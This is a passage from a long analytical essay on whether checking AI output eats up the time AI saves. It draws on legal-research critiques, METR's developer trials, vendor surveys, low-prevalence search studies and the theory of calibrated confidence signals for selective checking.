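Yuvaraj expresses his verification-value paradox as a formula in which the net value of AI is the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification. In his University of Auckland article, he offers it as a hypothesis about research, drafting and document review, where he expects the gain and the cost to rise together. He reasons that AI models can't determine whether facts are accurate and that users can't see how the models reach their answers. Lawyers must stand by everything they produce, so they have to verify all of it. He adds that as people trust AI more, its mistakes become more costly to clients and verification becomes more important.

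This last step is mistaken because the loss from an error is different from the time it takes to find it. Higher stakes make a check more worthwhile without making it longer. A citation takes as long to look up in a murder appeal as in a parking dispute. Lawyers may well check more thoroughly when more is at stake, but they would also research more thoroughly by hand, so the ratio of checking time to research time need not change. A draft is also no harder to check if the AI wrote it in ten seconds instead of a minute. Total checking time does rise if lawyers use the time they save to produce more work, but their output rises too.

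Yuvaraj cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms produced false information between 17% and 33% of the time. Those error rates are high, but they aren't enough on their own to make the net value negligible. Even if a lawyer had to redo the research for every faulty answer, checking every answer would save time as long as each check took less than 67% of the research time at the higher error rate, or 83% at the lower one. So the paradox holds only if checking a legal answer takes most of the time that the research would.

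Yuvaraj has no data on that, as a reply in Slaw points out. According to the reply, he also generalizes from legal research, where accuracy matters most, and gives one paragraph of a 28-page paper to transactional and in-house lawyers, who never go to court. It adds that he relies on dated studies of AI errors and ignores newer tools that retrieve real documents and validate citations.

A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice defended Yuvaraj in a comment on the Slaw article. The commenter argued that no data are needed to see that checking a case invented by AI is slow, because the lawyer has to search for something that doesn't exist. Textbooks and citation indexes don't create that problem. The point is fair where records are incomplete, but in a complete database a lawyer would quickly see that a case is missing. A real case that doesn't support the argument would take longer to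 catch, because the lawyer has to read it.

The commenter also thought that omissions add as much to the burden as inventions do. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) gives this some support. When New Jersey's public defender office tried language models, the problems included incomplete answers, invented material and missed legal nuance. A lawyer has to repeat the search to be sure that an AI hasn't overlooked a contrary precedent. The paper adds that generative models reveal little about their sources, which makes their answers harder to verify.

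Leigh Vickery argues more moderately in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) that verification requires little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. This is more plausible than a paradox covering all legal work, but a high-stakes task can also be quick to check. Confirming a filing deadline may take a minute, even though missing it could lose the case.

### Timing software developers

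Programming has better evidence, though the best-known study is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, using AI tools from February to June 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks that took two hours on average. The tasks came from large software projects to which the developers had contributed for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

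The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

Checking explains only part of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues labeled recordings of the developers' screens and found that the developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes, so the task would still take 108 minutes without any review or cleanup. The developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, and they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information.

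The 9% comes from 44 tasks with usable recordings, and it probably understates the checking, because testing and debugging have a separate label. Still, developers spent only 11 minutes on review for every 100 minutes of direct work, a ratio of 0.11. The ratio would be higher for code written entirely by AI, since these developers still wrote much of the code themselves, but the trial doesn't show that review takes nearly as long as the work.

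The bigger problem was that much of the output was unusable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In terms of the break-even condition, the error rate was high, and doing the work without AI took unusually little time because the developers knew their projects so well. There was moderate evidence that AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before.

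METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without it. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because people often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. The missing people and tasks were probably those for which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain was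 likely larger. It also thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. The update gives only total times, so we can't tell from it whether checking had become a larger or smaller part of the work.

### What workers report

Surveys reach more people than experiments do, but they depend on people knowing how long their work takes. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns that these answers may be too high, since developers in its first trial had overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave lower estimates of added value than any other group. Excluding METR's staff and contacts, only about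 2% of the people it emailed responded.

Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects results from several companies that have asked about checking. Foxit, which sells document software, found that executives believed AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output. Other users reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours 50 minutes on review. By these estimates, executives gained 16 minutes a week and other users lost 14.

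At face value, these figures are the strongest support for Evans's assumption, but they may count checking time twice. Someone who says that AI saves four hours a week may already have subtracted the time spent checking, in which case Foxit's comparison subtracts it again. And if people misjudge their time savings as badly as METR's developers did, a difference of 15 minutes a week is too small to rely on.

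The accounting software company Sage found that 48% of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week on verification, and that 19% spend more than 30, or over three quarters of a normal working week. Finance staff checked figures long before AI, so some respondents may have included work they would have done anyway.

Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, estimated that correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor AI output uses up 37% of the time AI saves. Most of that time goes to fixing errors rather than finding them. In a survey by Insightsoftware, which sells accounting software, most respondents said AI saved them between one and five hours a week. Checking AI output created extra work frequently for 20% of respondents and sometimes for 63%.

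All four companies sell software to businesses and have an interest in what these surveys find. Sage's report, for instance, recommends that organizations favor AI whose work people can easily review and explain, which a software company can offer. The surveys show that many office workers find checking burdensome, but they can't establish how long checking takes compared with doing the task directly, because none of them timed the same task done both ways.

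They can also miss checks that somebody else has to do. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that users who don't verify AI work pass the burden on to judges, teachers, managers, clients and colleagues. In a September 2025 survey of 1,150 US employees by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab, 40% said they had received polished but empty AI-made work in the previous month. A recipient's check may well take longer than the sender's would have, because the recipient may not know what the sender asked for or which parts the AI wrote.

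### Whether checking becomes the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues argue that as AI makes work cheaper to produce, people's capacity to verify it becomes the limit on the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. Firms automate a task when AI does it more cheaply than a person, and verify the result only when they can afford to. A growing range of work, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", is therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The shortage of people who can verify work gets worse if AI takes over junior jobs, because people gain the experience needed to check others' work in those jobs.

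The paper's evidence comes mainly from other studies, and most of it concerns production and employment. Murray's MIT Sloan summary, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, mentions that the accuracy of AI coding tools on SWE-bench, a programming test, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in one year. Catalini and colleagues also cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. The first figure shows that AI can do more work, and the second is consistent with fewer people learning to check it. Neither measures what a check costs or whether that cost has changed.

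Patterns of adoption are more direct evidence. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Sage's survey similarly found that organizations introduce AI first where staff can review its output quickly. This suggests that checking costs influence where people use AI, though early models were also best at these tasks.

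The claim is also partly true by definition. Once a check becomes automatic, as when a program passes a test, it counts as production in the model. Only checks that still need a person count as verification, so automation can hardly make verification easier. With proof assistants, for example, the machine now does most of what a mathematician would call verification, and a person only has to read the statement. The authors expect better monitoring tools to reduce the work in the remaining human checks, but they think AI's abilities will grow faster.

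Even if they are right, people shouldn't necessarily go back to doing the work themselves. Suppose a specialist needs ten hours to do a task and half an hour to check an AI's attempt, a ratio of 0.05. In an eight-hour day, the specialist can check 16 attempts but couldn't finish one task by hand. If the AI can produce thousands of attempts a day, checking is the bottleneck, yet the specialist still gets up to 20 times as much done as before. Catalini and colleagues see a danger in the thousands of attempts that nobody has time to check. A firm that profits from each additional output and bears little of the harm when one is wrong has a reason to release them unchecked.

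## How people choose what to check without a signal, and what they miss

Most users behave as if they can tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, though the argument for checking every answer or none assumes they can't. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively, and 11% never.

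Many of the selective checkers, a quarter of respondents, said they checked more when a mistake would have worse consequences, as in a university essay, and less when they only wanted a simple fact. Others relied on their impression of the answer. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct," one wrote. Another respondent was more likely to check an answer if it seemed illogical, if they knew too little to judge it, or if an error would do more harm.

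It makes sense for users to check the answers where an error would matter most, even if they have no idea where the errors are, as with the analyst's 20 valuation figures. Checking the answers that seem strange saves work only if wrong answers seem strange more often than right ones.

The survey by Ryser and colleagues probably overstates how much people check. They recruited respondents through a university, LinkedIn and email, and some who said they always verified output also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. The researchers cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

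### When suspicion works

About two thirds of the users in the survey had come across false output, and 58% of those said they recognized it by its poor content. We can't tell from this how reliable suspicion is, because someone who accepted a plausible wrong answer would remember it as correct and so wouldn't report it.

A better test is to plant errors and count how many of them people find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%.

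People who knew the programming language better fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Knowing a field helps because it gives the user an expectation that doesn't come from the AI. An analyst who knows that a company's revenue is about $3 billion will question a figure of $3 million, but not one that is off by 1%, like the wrong revenue figure in the valuation exercise.

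### Where suspicion fails

Feigh cites research showing that people find text more credible, and so more likely to be true, when it is easy to read. Clear writing may be some evidence of a human author's competence, but language models write just as fluently when they are wrong.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers offer for advice. They distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding in verifying it, and relying on it. All 18 studies in their main table looked at reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at doubt. We can therefore learn much more from these studies about how often people accept wrong advice than about why they do. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may never have doubted it, may have doubted it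 without checking, or may have checked and missed the error.

One of the studies recorded how 77 people used a language model to answer quizzes, summarize articles and plan trips while researchers inserted plausible misinformation into its replies. The people who relied on the model most tended to paste in whole paragraphs and not read the task carefully at the start. They also accepted misinformation after hesitating over it, so suspicion doesn't always lead to a check.

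People's judgment is weakest on hard questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell the difference, but only slightly. If every question came up equally often, about 57% of the suggestions they adopted would have been wrong, compared with 62% of all suggestions. When people rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 29% of the time, but the cost rule assumes that a user who catches an error can correct it.

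Users may also trust AI most when they know little. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which consumers who understood less about AI were more receptive to it, partly because it seemed magical to them. They add that nobody has yet studied whether being more receptive makes people rely on AI more. In the programming experiment, less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident in their solutions. One participant accepted code without understanding all of it because the tests passed.

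One of Ryser's respondents would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions outside their own knowledge. That is safer, but a user who suspects every answer in an unfamiliar field still has no reason to check one before another.

### Checks that miss the error

So far the analyst has caught every error in the rows they checked. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed some defects, although most of them did check. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they went beyond the required tests. In 23 of these, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40, participants examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those targeted checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants who made targeted checks recognized the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed without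 a targeted check, for a total of 28.

One task was to total a club member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might miss this, and so might a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time, but fixed the defect in another task only 8% of the time. The detection rate (d), the share of wrong outputs that a check catches, therefore depends on both who does the check and how well it suits the error.

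The participants usually didn't realize when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that looking for longer would have helped.

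Other studies of AI agents also found that people miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing a record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person ran three physics experiments with a team of AI agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. The agents also caught errors, which left fewer for the person to find, so these percentages don't measure how many errors someone checking alone would detect.

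### The detection rate in the cost rule

When checks can miss errors, a checked answer costs c for the check, plus pdD for redoing the errors it catches, plus p(1 − d)L for those it misses. An unchecked answer still costs pL. The difference, before paying for the check, is

p · d · (L − D).

This is what a check is worth, and checking pays only if it is more than c.

In the example with 100 figures, 10% of them wrong, suppose each six-minute check has a 50% chance of catching an error. Checking everything then takes 600 minutes, redoing the five errors caught takes 50, and the five missed errors add another 600 minutes of lost time. The total is 1,250 minutes, compared with 1,200 for checking nothing and 1,000 for finding all the figures by hand. With perfect checks, checking everything took 700 minutes and was the best policy.

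Checking everything beats checking nothing only if the detection rate is above about 55%, and it beats direct work only if the rate is above about 73%. These thresholds assume that the analyst makes no mistakes when working by hand. With the 2% human error rate from the earlier example, direct work does worse than even checking nothing.

Poor checking can also mislead the analyst about the AI's error rate. After checking all 100 figures and finding five errors, the analyst might conclude that the rate is 5%. At that rate, accepting the next batch unchecked would lose 600 minutes to errors on average, much less than the 1,000 minutes needed to do the work directly. But the true rate is 10%, so the average loss will be 1,200 minutes.

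The analyst can still use the five errors found to tell whether checking is better than not checking, because the share of checks that find an error is p · d. Here that share is 5%, so a check saves 5.5 minutes on average and takes six. To decide whether to use the AI at all, the analyst also needs to know how many errors the checks missed.

### Why people miss rare errors

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are almost never there. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner studied how rarity affects this kind of search. They had people look for targets in images somewhat like X-rays of baggage, with no time limit. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence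 effect* (2025) lists later studies that found it in searches for letters, driving hazards and signs of disease.

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing give up sooner on each new image. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff proposed instead that people often notice the target but have already pressed the wrong key out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Without corrections, people missed 10% of tools when half of the images had one and 31% when 2% did. With corrections, they missed 4% and 10%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

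This matters for AI because someone checking a document can usually go back. They also take minutes on each figure, while Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per image. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect explained missed cancers, because radiologists also work much more slowly than the participants did.

A later experiment with radiologists suggests that it does explain some of them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that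 the group had missed during normal work. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew the second session was a test.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they say one is present, but their ability to tell targets from other things doesn't reliably change. Professionals showed this effect about as much as novices did. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, so laboratory studies may overstate it for jobs without such feedback.

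Checking AI output is usually one of those jobs. These studies all used images, so the miss rates may not apply to documents. But someone comparing figures with a filing could easily come to require stronger evidence before reporting an error. After 40 correct figures in a row, an analyst who sees a mismatch may assume they have misread the table and move on.

People may miss an error because its kind is rare, even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, an analyst used to finding figures from the wrong year may not notice one from the wrong company.

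An employer could plant known errors to keep reviewers alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that scattering known targets through a letter search, with feedback after each, reduced the effect. The benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared among the planted ones, so planting wrong years may do little to help reviewers notice wrong companies. The employer could also estimate reviewers' detection rate from the share of planted errors they catch, as Evans and colleagues suggest for radiology.

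### Less vigilance as AI improves

People also check less carefully when a machine is usually right, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. Feigh points out that checking can feel unproductive when people keep finding nothing wrong, and that they may gradually become less vigilant. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

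Another recalled that an invented article "snapped me out of it". This effect may fade quickly. In the experiment, when a task with a silent defect came right after one with failed tests, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This is weak evidence, because the 11 cases came from only six people and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one.

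Some loss of vigilance is reasonable, because under the cost rule people should check less when there are fewer errors. It becomes a problem when people relax more than the error rate justifies, or relax on a new kind of task because the AI did well on an old one.

The table illustrates what could happen to the analyst as AI improves. It uses the miss rates of Fleck and Mitroff's participants who couldn't correct their answers, so it isn't a forecast for document checking.

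| AI error rate | Share of errors that checks miss | Errors left in 100 figures after checking all | What one check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 49.5 minutes |
| 10% | 19% | 1.9 | 8.9 minutes |
| 2% | 31% | 0.6 | 1.5 minutes |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the value of a check falls by more than four fifths, because there are fewer errors to find and the analyst is less likely to notice each one. The lower detection rate alone can change whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose a missed error loses 400 minutes instead of 120. At a 2% error rate, a perfect check would be worth 7.8 minutes, more than the six it takes. But a check that misses 31% of errors is worth only 5.4 minutes, so the analyst should skip it.

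A more accurate AI leaves fewer wrong figures in the finished report as long as the analyst keeps checking. But with the original loss of 120 minutes per missed error, a six-minute check at a 2% error rate takes more time than it can be expected to save, so an analyst who checks only when that saves time on average will stop. The report will then contain two wrong figures on average, about as many as when the AI made five times as many errors and the analyst checked every answer.

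## What a confidence signal must do to make selective checking pay

The analyst has to check every figure or none because nothing indicates which ones are more likely to be wrong. A confidence signal could change that. It is any percentage, hedge, highlight or other mark that indicates how likely an output is to be right.

Suppose the assistant highlights 20 of the 100 figures as doubtful, and these include eight of the ten wrong ones. Checking only the highlighted figures takes 120 minutes, redoing the eight wrong ones takes 80, and another 240 are lost to the two remaining errors. The total is 440 minutes, compared with 700 for checking everything.

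Now suppose that only four of the ten errors are among the highlighted figures. A highlighted figure is still twice as likely to be wrong as the average one. But the other 80 figures contain six errors, a rate of 7.5%, which is above the break-even rate of about 5.5%, so the analyst should check those too. Checking only the highlighted figures brings the total to 880 minutes. Checking everything takes 700, the same as with no highlights, so the highlights save no time.

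A highlight helps only if it leads the analyst to treat highlighted and unhighlighted answers differently. That makes sense when the break-even rate, here 5.5%, lies between the two groups' error rates. The strong highlights, which contain eight errors, meet this condition because the error rates are 40% for highlighted answers and 2.5% for the rest. The weak highlights do not, because the rates are 20% and 7.5%, both above 5.5%.

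The break-even rate falls as the loss from a missed error rises, so whether the same highlights are useful depends on that loss. Without highlights, the analyst should check nothing when the loss is below 70 minutes and everything when it is above. With the strong highlights, checking only the highlighted figures is best when the loss is between 25 and 250 minutes. Above 250, the analyst should also check the other 80 figures, although only two of them are wrong. With the weak highlights, selective checking is best only between 40 and 90 minutes.

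A signal can also show where checking is a waste of time. Among the strong highlights, 40% of the figures are wrong, so checking and correcting them takes ten minutes per figure on average, the same as finding them by hand. If the share were any higher, it would be quicker for the analyst to ignore the AI's highlighted figures and find them by hand. Finding them by hand has a bigger advantage when checks are unreliable. If each check caught only half of the errors, checking the 20 highlighted figures would bring the total to 880 minutes, while finding those 20 by hand, without mistakes, would keep it at 440.

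### Calibration and discrimination

A signal that states a percentage can be accurate in two different ways. It is calibrated if the percentages match how often the answers are right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define perfect calibration as

Pr(answer is right | stated confidence = t) = t, for every t from 0 to 1.

Of the answers with 80% confidence, for example, 80% are right.

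Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers it attaches to them. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and a signal unrelated to correctness gives 0.5.

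A system that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores are useless for choosing what to check. An analyst who sees "90%" beside all 100 figures learns the error rate of the batch but not which figures to check first. A system that assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has perfect discrimination, even though it is terribly calibrated. Anyone who noticed the pattern could find all ten errors from the scores alone.

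It is easier for a model to judge how many questions it can solve than to judge which ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to answer it or pass it to a stronger system. One version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose to answer 82.4% of a set of math questions and could solve 81.8% of them, meaning it got them right at least once in five attempts. Yet only 79% of its decisions were correct, so it would have done slightly better by choosing to answer every question. A different training method raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

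### Separating the two in one score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

To split the score, group together the answers that have the same stated confidence. Let group k contain a share w_k of the answers, with stated confidence f_k and actual accuracy a_k, and let a be the accuracy over all the answers. Then

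Brier score = Σ w_k (f_k − a_k)² − Σ w_k (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum measures miscalibration and is zero when every group's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The second sum measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the average, a form of discrimination, and lowers the score. The last term depends only on the overall error rate and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the analyst's batch.

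The table applies this to four signals. The last column gives the analyst's lowest possible total time if they know the true error rate in each group and can check all, some or none of the figures.

| Signal | Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Lowest total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every figure | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 700 |
| Weak highlights | 80% on 20 figures, 92.5% on 80 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.088 | 700 |
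| Strong highlights | 60% on 20, 97.5% on 80 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.068 | 440 |
| Strong highlights, overconfident | 98% on 20, 99% on 80 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.097 | 440 |

The overconfident signal has the worst Brier score, worse even than a constant 90%. But it separates correct figures from wrong ones as well as the calibrated strong highlights do, so an analyst who knew the actual error rate at each of its confidence levels could save just as much time.

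AUROC is unaffected by miscalibration, but it doesn't determine the saving either, because it summarizes the whole ordering of the answers, while the analyst has to choose a single cutoff. A signal that marks only five figures, all of them wrong, has an AUROC of 0.75, and so does one that marks 55 figures, including all ten wrong ones. At the usual loss of 120 minutes per missed error, the narrow signal reduces the total to 650 minutes and the broad one to 430. If a missed error loses only 50 minutes, the narrow signal is better, with a total of 300 minutes against 430.

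### Chow's rule and what calibration adds

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should name a character and when it should reject it as too unclear. In the version in Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a correct answer carries no penalty, a wrong one carries a penalty of 1, and a rejection carries a fixed penalty r. If an answer has a probability s of being right, the average penalty for accepting it is 1 − s. The machine should therefore accept the answer when s is at least 1 − r and reject it otherwise.

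For the analyst, rejecting a figure means checking it, and r is the break-even rate of about 5.5%. The analyst should therefore accept a figure if it is at least 94.5% likely to be right. This applies the cost rule to each answer's own chance of error instead of the batch average.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply the same idea while a model is still working on its answer. They score a right answer as 1, a wrong one as 0, and a fallback, such as asking a human expert, as something in between. The model stops when its estimated chance of success falls below the value of the fallback, so it gives up sooner when the fallback is better.

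Chow's rule requires an actual probability. Calibrated percentages provide one, so the analyst can set the threshold directly from the stakes. If an error in a valuation figure loses 500 minutes, the analyst should accept that figure only at 98.8% confidence or more. For a background figure, where an error loses 25 minutes, 60% is enough. The analyst can use the same signal for both figures without first collecting data on past errors.

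The same calculation can go badly wrong if the signal is miscalibrated. The overconfident percentages are 98% or 99% for every figure. Both are above 94.5%, so an analyst who trusted them would check nothing, and the total would be 1,200 minutes, 500 more than if the analyst had ignored the signal and checked everything.

An analyst who distrusts the confidence percentages can still use their order. Someone with time for only 20 checks should check the 20 figures with the lowest confidence. But the order doesn't show whether 20 checks are enough. To find out, the analyst would have to sample the remaining figures. That requires 54 checks, all finding no error, and takes 324 minutes, more than the 260 minutes that the strong highlights save on one batch. The sampling is worthwhile only if the analyst will use the same signal on many similar batches.

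### Coverage and selective risk

A threshold determines both coverage, which is the share of answers the user accepts without checking, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers. With the strong highlights, the analyst accepts 80 of the 100 figures, and two of those are wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2.5%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee on selective risk from a guarantee on the chance that a wrong answer gets through. In the example the numbers are close, since the two accepted errors are 2% of all 100 figures. But if the analyst accepted only ten figures and two were wrong, the share of all figures would still be 2% while selective risk would be 20%. A guarantee that no more than 2% of outputs will be accepted errors may therefore mean little to someone who relies on the accepted ones.

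Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If the signal has no discrimination, the curve is flat, at 10% in the example, because the accepted figures are wrong as often as the rest. With a perfect ordering, the analyst could accept 90% of the figures at zero risk. Beyond that point every additional figure is wrong, and selective risk at coverage κ is 1 − 0.9/κ, reaching 10% when the analyst accepts everything. Real signals fall between these two curves. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between a signal's curve and the perfect one the selective classification gap.

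Selective risk may fall a lot along the curve and still be too high. In one of Davidov and colleagues' tests, the small model Phi-3 got 16% of a set of olympiad-style math problems right. When their method kept the most promising tenth of its attempts, 64% of those were right. Selective risk had fallen from 84% to 36%, but few people would accept answers that are wrong more than a third of the time.

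The analyst can also pick the wrong point on the curve by looking only at the average error rate of the accepted figures. Suppose the analyst, wanting to do fewer checks, accepts five of the strongly highlighted figures along with the 80 others. On average, two of the five will be wrong, so selective risk rises to 4.7%. That is still below the break-even rate of 5.5%, but the total rises from 440 minutes to 630 because the five extra figures have an error rate of 40%. The analyst should accept another figure only if its own chance of being wrong is below the break-even rate.

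### Why correcting the percentages rarely changes the choice

Developers often correct overconfidence after training by comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy on test questions, then adjusting the numbers to match. Such an adjustment might turn 99% into 97.5% and 98% into 60%. The answers stay in the same order of confidence, so at any coverage the user accepts the same answers and gets the same errors. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) both point out that such an adjustment doesn't change common measures of selective performance.

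*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC of the models' confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, close to the 0.83 and 0.61 of the analyst's strong and weak highlights. Grimbly calculated that, starting with its most confident answers, a model could answer an average of 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its own English error rate.

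Correcting the confidence scores separately for each model and language reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 43 percentage points to about five, but the share of questions the models could answer stayed at about 7.5%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised that share to about 51%. Even then, the models could not have answered the other 49% because they got too many questions wrong.

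Rabanser and Papernot found much the same in image recognition. Temperature scaling, a widely used correction, made confidence better calibrated but left the selective classification gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained models reduced the gap most, because it changed how the images were ranked. Temperature scaling can still reorder answers slightly, which may explain why some earlier studies found that it helped. Other corrections make discrimination worse. If a correction puts all scores between 80% and 100% into one band, for example, the user can no longer tell the best answers in that band from the worst.

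Calibration can improve discrimination when developers calibrate each kind of task separately. Suppose half of the analyst's figures are simple extractions, all correct, and half are reconciliations, 80% correct, roughly the rates that Ahuja found. A system that assigns 90% confidence to every figure is calibrated over the whole batch but wrong about both groups. If developers calibrated each group separately, the system would assign 100% to the extractions and 80% to the reconciliations. The analyst could then check only the 50 reconciliations, which would take 400 minutes. Calibration comes closer to predicting individual errors as developers divide the tasks more finely.

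### A model of uneven reliability

The examples so far take it as given that some answers are more doubtful than others. The University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans offers a theory of why in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). "Jagged intelligence" is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for systems that do very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar.

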